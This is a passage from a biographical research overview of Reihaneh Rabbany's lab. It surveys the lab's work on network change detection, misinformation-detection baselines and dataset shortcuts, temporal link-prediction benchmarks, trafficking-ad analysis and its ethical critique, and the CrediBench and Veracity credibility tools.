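LAD had the best overall results, but it tied with EdgeMonitoring on three tests and with the activity vector on a fourth. It beat every other method only when the links were redrawn. EdgeMonitoring tracks particular pairs of nodes, so it fails when individual links change but the communities do not. LAD's advantage here is useful because many real links, such as messages between classmates, do not last from one snapshot to the next.

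The tests on real data were small, with two known dates in each. In the student network, LAD found the end of the spring term but chose the day before the autumn term began, which counted as a miss. In the Senate data, it found the 100th Congress, when collaboration was high, and the 104th, after the Republican victory of 1994. The activity vector, an older method that uses a different summary of the network and only a short window, found one of the two. When Huang and colleagues gave it LAD's two windows, it found both, so some of LAD's success came from the windows rather than the Laplacian.

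The team also built a network from votes in Canada's House of Commons between 2006 and 2019, with a link from each member who voted for a bill to its sponsor. Godbout advised on unusual voting patterns. LAD picked out 2013, when Justin Trudeau became Liberal leader, and 2015, when his party won a majority and the House grew from 308 seats to 338. These explanations are plausible, but there was no list of correct dates to check them against, and it is easy to find an important political event in most years.

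The team also compared LAD's scores with simpler properties of the networks. In the test with lasting changes, the strongest rank correlation, with the number of separate pieces in the network, was only 0.17. Huang and colleagues took such results as a sign that LAD does not depend on any single property. This makes it flexible, but an analyst cannot tell from a high score what changed. *Laplacian Change Point Detection for Single and Multi-view Dynamic Graphs* (2023) extended the approach to networks with several kinds of links.

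### Simple baselines for detecting misinformation

The lab's other main result from these years was about text. By 2020, researchers had built many elaborate systems to detect false stories on social media. Some combined a tweet's words with its replies, the users who shared it or the objects in its images. Researchers compare such systems with baselines, simpler methods that a good system should beat, but many were still using baselines from before transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models.

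In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021), Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany tested nine language models, eight of them transformers. The models ranged from BERT-Tiny, with 4 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to Funnel, with 468 million. Each had already learned general patterns of language from large collections of text. Pelrine and colleagues added a simple layer to each to choose a label, then trained the whole model further on labelled tweets. They used the same basic, untuned settings for every model.

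The main datasets were:

- PHEME, with 6,425 tweets about nine news events. Journalists had marked rumours and later recorded whether they proved true.
- FakeNewsNet, with articles checked by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop and about 1.7 million related tweets. The models judged each tweet, and the majority decided the label of the article.
- Twitter15 and Twitter16, with 1,490 and 818 tweets. They mix tweets about stories from fact-checking sites with random tweets.
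- WNUT-2020, where the task was to find informative tweets about COVID-19, not false ones.

The next table compares the best earlier result on each task with the results of BERT-Tiny and RoBERTa, which has the best average rank of the language models. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, out of 100.

| Task | Best earlier method | RoBERTa | BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, true or false | 82.5 | 93.2 | 81.6 |
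| PHEME, rumour or not | 87.6 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| PHEME, three labels | 66.7 | 87.7 | 67.3 |
| PHEME, four labels | 75.3 | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| PHEME, three labels, unseen event | 51.3 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| Twitter15, four labels | 91.0 | 81.8 | 54.6 |
| Twitter16, four labels | 92.4 | 84.8 | 48.8 |
| Twitter15, true or false | 82.5 | 94.4 | 77.8 |
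| Twitter16, true or false | 75.9 | 95.7 | 77.8 |
| WNUT-2020 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 79.9 |

RoBERTa beat the earlier methods on seven of the twelve tasks, often by a wide margin. Even BERT-Tiny beat them on three. RoBERTa lost narrowly on WNUT-2020, but the leading entries there also relied on large language models, so the result doesn't show that elaborate methods work better.

The most important limit on this success is that RoBERTa did poorly on an event it had not been trained on. It scored 87.7 in the ordinary three-label test, where the training and test data included tweets about the same events. When Pelrine and colleagues trained it on four events and tested it on a fifth, the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, its score fell to 29.0, about what guessing would give. It had probably learned the topics of the training events instead of general signs of a false rumour. A detector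 like this may work well on a known conspiracy theory but fail when a new story breaks.

Some of the high scores also reflected faults in the data. The first digits of a tweet's ID reveal roughly when the user posted it. Pelrine and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those digits alone. On Twitter15, which has four labels, it scored 72.1 with two digits and 80.1 with three, compared with about 25 for guessing. On Twitter16 it came close to the best published method. Tweets with different labels tended to come from different periods in these datasets, even though a tweet's date should have almost no connection to whether it is true.

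A model that reads the text can pick up the date indirectly. In Twitter15, no tweet labeled true or false contained "Clinton" or "Trump", so a model could rule out both labels if it saw either name. The problem in Twitter16 was 12 exact copies and 5 near-copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs, from which a model could learn that the word "Steve" means a story is false. Copies had similarly inflated the scores of the trafficking classifiers at Carnegie Mellon.

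These faults weaken the case for both the simple baselines and the elaborate methods. Two of RoBERTa's seven wins were on Twitter15 and Twitter16. Without those datasets, it won five of eight tasks, including GossipCop, where the ID test also beat chance, scoring 66.2 against 49.9. On PolitiFact, the ID test scored 77.3, against 50.1 for chance. WNUT-2020 did not have this problem.

Pelrine and colleagues argued that anyone proposing an elaborate system should compare it with recent language models, using exactly the same training and test data. Another option is to build systems whose language model can be replaced as better ones appear. Researchers who add replies or user data should show that this information improves on what a model can learn from the text. Pelrine and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should abandon elaborate systems, which can have other strengths, such as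 explaining their decisions.

For new datasets, they recommended running the ID test before publication. If it reveals a problem, researchers can replace the true tweets with others from the same dates as the false ones, which is easier than finding new false ones. Repeated wording would still need separate treatment. Such shortcuts remained a research problem years later, and *Truth over Tricks* (2025) examined detectors' reliance on features such as sentiment, style and topic.

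## The Complex Data Lab from 2022 to 2026

### Easy tests for link prediction

The 2021 paper on misinformation had shown that a detector could score well by exploiting faults in its test data. The lab soon found a similar problem in research on temporal graphs, which are networks that change over time. A common task in this field is link prediction, guessing which pairs of nodes will have a link at a given moment. By 2022 the best methods had nearly perfect scores on most standard datasets. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Farimah Poursafaei, Shenyang Huang, Pelrine and Rabbany argued that the tests were too easy. Poursafaei and Huang were equal first authors.

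A test of link prediction needs false links as well as real ones. Researchers usually made a false link by keeping one end of a real link and choosing the other end at random. Most pairs of nodes in a large network are never linked, so a random pair is almost always new, while real links often recur. A method can therefore do well by predicting a link only for pairs that were linked before.

EdgeBank, the paper's baseline, does this by storing past links in a list, without any training. One version keeps every past link, and the other keeps only those from a recent window as long as the test period. In the usual test on 13 datasets, EdgeBank was competitive with five leading neural networks. It beat complex models on records of music listening, emails at the energy company Enron and trade between countries.

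Poursafaei and colleagues then proposed two harder kinds of false link:

- **Historical.** The link occurred in the training data but is absent at the moment of the test.
- **Inductive.** The link first occurred during the test period and is absent at the moment of the test.

If an airline flies from Montreal to Toronto on most days, a random false link might join Montreal to an airfield the airline has never served, and EdgeBank would correctly reject it. A historical false link would be Montreal to Toronto on a day without a flight, which EdgeBank with a full memory would wrongly accept. Predicting whether a known route will run on a given day is also more useful than ruling out a route the airline has never flown.

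The harder tests changed the methods' ranking. CAWN, a neural network that had done best overall in the usual test, saw its scores fall sharply on the music and Enron data. EdgeBank with the short memory came second overall on historical false links and first on five datasets, including flights and United Nations votes. EdgeBank with the full memory did much worse, but this was almost guaranteed because its memory contains all the historical false links.

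CAWN's results also correlated most closely with those of full-memory EdgeBank, and the methods with the highest correlations tended to lose the most performance in the harder tests. Poursafaei and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods rely heavily on memorisation. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only five neural networks.

### The Temporal Graph Benchmark

The lab and collaborators at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere next built a benchmark, a fixed set of data and scoring rules for comparing methods. *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (Huang, Poursafaei et al., 2023) presented nine datasets, seven of them new, and a public leaderboard. The largest dataset has about 73 million links, compared with 2.4 million in the largest dataset of the 2022 paper. Huang and Poursafaei again shared first authorship, and Rabbany was last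 author.

The benchmark also changed the scoring. A method must rank the real destination among many false ones, rather than judge one false link for each real one as in the usual test. Half of the false destinations are historical where possible. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the real destination's rank. For example, a method that ranks the real destination first, second and tenth in three cases scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53.

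The next table gives scores on two of the datasets. One records who edited which Wikipedia page, and the other records who reviewed which Amazon product.

| Method | Wikipedia edits | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | 0.749 | 0.341 |
| CAWN | 0.711 | 0.193 |
| EdgeBank, short memory | 0.571 | 0.025 |
| TGN | 0.396 | 0.349 |
| TGAT | 0.141 | 0.355 |
| GraphMixer | 0.118 | 0.521 |

The methods ranked the true destination against every other possible one for Wikipedia but against only 100 false ones for Amazon, so scores are better compared within a column than between columns. The order of the methods is almost reversed between the two datasets. GraphMixer, the best method on Amazon, did poorly on Wikipedia. Only 11 per cent of the links in the Wikipedia test are new, compared with 99 per cent in the Amazon test, where EdgeBank's stored links are of almost no use.

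Some neural networks ran out of memory on the larger datasets. TGN did not, and it scored 0.705 on flights against 0.387 for EdgeBank, but it barely led on cryptocurrency payments, with 0.586 against 0.580. Four of the nine datasets involve a different task, such as predicting how a listener will divide their time among musical genres over the next week. On those four, simple rules such as repeating the last known value or taking a moving average often beat the neural networks.

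Some of the benchmark's first published scores were too low. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Temporal Graph Benchmark*, Yu (2023) reran the tests with different software and got much better results from some methods, but confirmed that performance varies widely between datasets. The benchmark has since become a standard resource, and *A Survey on Temporal Interaction Graph Representation Learning* (2025) includes it in a short list of key tools. As recently as 2025, *Base3* described EdgeBank as one of the simplest competitive baselines for link prediction.

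### Hydra

Methods for temporal graphs usually need separate training for each network and task. In *Hydra*, Shamsi, Rabbany and colleagues (2026) trained one model on many networks and applied it to new ones. Kiarash Shamsi of the University of Manitoba was first author and Rabbany was second. Huang also took part.

Hydra predicts properties of a whole network, such as whether it will have more links in the next snapshot. One part of the model follows individual nodes and their neighbours over time, and another uses the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, as the lab's 2020 change-detection method did. Computing all the eigenvalues is too slow for a large network, so Hydra estimates how they are distributed and stores the result as 20 numbers. The model combines both parts to make three predictions at once.

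Shamsi and colleagues trained Hydra on 32 networks of cryptocurrency payments and tested it on 20 others. The scores below are AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Will it grow or shrink? | Hydra | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Largest connected part | 0.759 | 0.686 |
| Number of nodes | 0.734 | 0.652 |
| Number of links | 0.753 | 0.727 |

Most of the other methods had trained on earlier data from the test networks, which makes Hydra's lead more impressive. Hydra also had the smallest average error in predicting the numbers of links and new nodes. Shamsi and colleagues called it competitive at predicting the number of well-connected nodes, which is generous, since its average error was fourth lowest of eight methods and its average rank across the networks was seventh.

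Hydra's results on networks outside cryptocurrency were uneven. On a Reddit network, adding the cryptocurrency data to a training set of social networks raised its AUC for predicting growth in links from 0.604 to 0.769. On a network from the question site MathOverflow, the same mixed training gave 0.630, below the 0.782 of MiNT, an earlier model for transfer between networks. Hydra trained 22 times as fast as MiNT, partly because it learned three tasks in one run and partly because it used half as many networks.

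### T-NET and weak supervision

InfoShield could group similar escort ads but could not identify the kind of activity behind a group. *T-NET* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish between trafficking, independent sex work and spam. Pratheeksha Nair, a doctoral student at McGill, was the first author and Rabbany was the last.

A reliable label can take months or years of investigation, so Nair and colleagues used weak supervision, which trains a model on easily produced but noisy labels. With advice from criminologists, survivors and other experts, they wrote 12 rules that each vote for one kind of activity or abstain, and used the majority vote as the label. For instance, a group of ads that offers four or more people gets a vote for trafficking.

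The rules varied enormously in quality. The table shows how often six of them were right on the real ads.

| Rule | Votes for | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Several people advertised | Trafficking | 6.5% |
| Suspicious keywords | Trafficking | 20.5% |
| Several images with one phone number | Trafficking | 85.5% |
| Keywords typical of independent work | Independent work | 94.9% |
| Limits on the services offered | Independent work | 93.7% |
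| Ads spread across the country | Spam | 75.0% |

On average, the rules were right 53 per cent of the time and labelled only 10.7 per cent of the ads. T-NET is meant to make up for this by using the connections between ads. InfoShield first groups the ads by wording. Each group becomes a node, and groups that share a phone number, email address or social media account are joined by an edge. A neural network then learns from each group's features, its neighbours and the majority labels.

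According to the paper's explanation, the training gives more weight to groups on which the rules agree, but the printed algorithm would do the reverse. T-NET also uses community detection and learns similar descriptions for groups in the same community.

The real test data had 438 groups from 10,199 ads, which collaborators had labelled by hand. T-NET's overall F1 score was 0.74, against 0.67 for PI-GNN, the best earlier method. The gain came from recognising independent sex workers, where T-NET scored 0.66 against 0.51. This matters because a mistake there can send police after someone working by choice. T-NET was barely better at detecting trafficking, with 0.83 against 0.82, and did worse on spam, though the data contained only nine spam groups.

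Nair and colleagues could not publish the real ads, so they also made an artificial collection. They had the language model GPT-3.5 write 7,236 ads, copied them with small changes and added invented contact details. T-NET's lead was larger on this collection, 0.78 to 0.55. But they had marked the trafficking ads with keywords from their own labelling rules, which made those ads easier for the rules to identify than real traffickers' ads would be. The collection is more useful for other researchers to try out methods than as proof that T-NET works.

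### Doubts about detection

The following year, members of the same group questioned whether anyone should build such tools. In *Reframing AI-for-Good*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure called Radical Questioning for use before any design work. Nair was again first author and Rabbany last. The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

The procedure has five steps:

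1. Ask what the social problem is and who gets to define it.
2. Identify everyone the tool would affect.
3. Study the complications of the subject with them.
4. Work through the ethical concerns, including privacy, fairness and accountability.
5. Keep seeking feedback, and be willing to stop.

Nair and Lefebvre's team began their project by asking how to detect trafficking in escort ads. InfoShield and T-NET both relied on evidence that traffickers usually write their victims' ads. The team pointed to research showing that some people in the sex trade write their own ads or negotiate the wording, even when they work with a third party, which makes similar wording weaker evidence of control.

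Nair and colleagues' deeper objection concerns the labels. T-NET's designers tried to reduce false alarms, which they knew harm sex workers. But an alarm can be judged false only against a correct answer, and police, courts, survivors and sex workers disagree about what counts as exploitation. A more accurate model would reproduce whichever definition its labellers used. Nair and colleagues cited T-NET among the methods that depend on contestable risk factors and keywords, and warned that sex workers may censor their ads if they know software is looking for certain words.

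The two papers also differ on privacy. In 2024 the group reasoned that people who post public ads have no reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2025 it argued that a tool can comply with privacy law and still hurt people, for example by drawing police attention to someone who has done nothing wrong.

The case for detection is mainly practical. Police already search thousands of ads by hand, and T-NET could give them a shorter list of connected groups to examine. It did not use age, ethnicity or physical descriptions, and it judged groups rather than single ads. Its designers consulted survivors every two weeks and obtained ethics approval and a legal review. Automated detection has also led to real cases. Donovan (2025) reported in *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* that unusual payments flagged by software at the bank Santander led to the discovery of a trafficking network.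 That software analysed bank transactions, though, so its success is weak evidence that detection works on escort ads.

Neither side has a count of the victims such tools have helped and the sex workers they have harmed, which would be the most useful evidence. The criticism is strongest when police use the output as grounds for action, and weaker when an investigator uses the tool only to sort leads, although even this use brings people to police attention.

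After dropping detection, the group began designing a tool that would let survivors store and control their own evidence, because prosecutions rely heavily on victims' testimony and courts sometimes discount it. An advisory board that includes survivors oversees the work. The tool still needs user studies, so it is not yet known whether it helps. Nair and colleagues admitted that Radical Questioning gives no ready answers and can become an empty gesture if a team is unwilling to change its plans. In a shorter version, *Ask before you Build*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) recommended that institutions make not building a normal option.

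### Better data on misinformation

The lab's misinformation research went from finding faults in a few datasets to checking the field's data as a whole. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) was runner-up for best datasets paper at KDD 2025. Its first author was Camille Thibault, a political science student whom Godbout supervised, and Rabbany was a co-author. The team collected 75 datasets and closely examined 36 datasets of claims and 9 of paragraphs. It released the collection with a common set of labels and a toolkit for finding misleading shortcuts, such as the dates and repeated words that had inflated scores in 2021.

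Many claims were also too vague to judge. "The unemployment rate has doubled", for example, needs a place and a period. The team also found that accuracy and F1 scores are no longer enough to evaluate language models that write out their answers, because a single label cannot show whether the reasoning was sound. A later project on Rabbany's Mila publication list found ambiguous claims across five fact-checking benchmarks. Missing time frames were the main source of ambiguity, and the systems became more confident when their evidence conflicted.

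### CrediBench

Most of these datasets treat each claim separately, but readers often judge a claim by its source. *CrediBench* (2026) combined the lab's research on networks and misinformation by mapping links between websites. Emma Kondrup and Sebastian Sabry, both at McGill and Mila, were equal first authors, and their co-authors included Rabbany, Huang, Godbout and Pelrine.

They built the network from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each node is a web domain, with text from its pages, and each edge is a hyperlink. The December 2024 snapshot has 45 million nodes and 1 billion edges. The first version of the paper used only that month. The KDD 2026 version covers eight months and analyses three of them, around the 2024 US election.

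The task is to predict how credible a domain is. The team had scores between 0 and 1, based on expert ratings, for 11,520 domains. A model that combined text, links and changes over time was off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for the best earlier method.

The team also assembled yes-or-no labels for 662,575 domains, on which the combined model raised accuracy from 56 to 85 per cent. This second result is weaker evidence about misinformation than the size of the set suggests, because about 650,000 of the labels come from collections of phishing and legitimate sites and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. A fake bank page and a misleading news site are both unreliable, but they are likely to show different signs of it.

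### Veracity

Veracity is a fact-checking tool for the public. *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), an article by the Montreal AI research consortium IVADO, names Godbout as co-leader of the team. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the system, lists Godbout, Rabbany and Pelrine as equal advisors and Taylor Lynn Curtis of Mila as first author. The design follows an earlier method for combining a language model with web search, from a paper Rabbany also co-wrote.

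A check goes through these steps:

1. The user types or pastes a claim.
2. A language model draws on what it learned in training and, if necessary, searches the web.
3. The system looks up credibility ratings for the sources it finds. The ratings come from earlier research and favour established news organisations over little-known sites.
4. The model gives the claim a score from 0 per cent (false or completely unreliable) to 100 per cent (true or completely reliable) and explains it.
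5. The user sees the score, explanation and sources, with a recommendation to share the claim only if the score is above 60 per cent.

The language model produces the score itself, so a score of 70 per cent does not mean that seven in ten such claims are true. Curtis and colleagues described how the system works but did not test how often its scores are right. Veracity's main advantage over an ordinary chatbot is that users can inspect the sources and their ratings. Its wording is deliberately mild, and may describe a claim as probably inaccurate or the available sources as unreliable instead of calling the claim completely false.

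According to IVADO, the team acknowledges several limits. The same claim can get slightly different scores on different attempts, and the system has trouble with questions that depend on an unstated date. Searches in French miss sources that appear in English. In one demonstration in French, Wikipedia came out as the most credible source, which Godbout considered not very relevant to that kind of claim. The system also depends on Llama 3.3, a model from the American company Meta that the team does not control.

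The source ratings are fixed for now. The team wants them to change with what a site publishes and which sites it links to, and CrediBench collects both kinds of information.

In May 2026 the Canadian Senate added Veracity to the resources it offers senators and their staff for checking claims. Its addition is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Her position in late 2026

Rabbany took part in the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) on 26 April, according to her conference profile, *Reihany RABBANY* (SCAI, 2025). Researchers met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and keep them under control once they are in use.

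Three of her doctoral students finished in 2025. Huang, who co-authored most of the lab's work on temporal graphs, has since moved to the University of Oxford and still publishes with her.

In November 2026 Mila's profile *Reihaneh Rabbany* still listed her as an assistant professor. The recent papers on the profile include several on a newer subject, using language models to simulate how people interact. One examines whether simulated people behave differently when a researcher rewords their instructions without changing the meaning.
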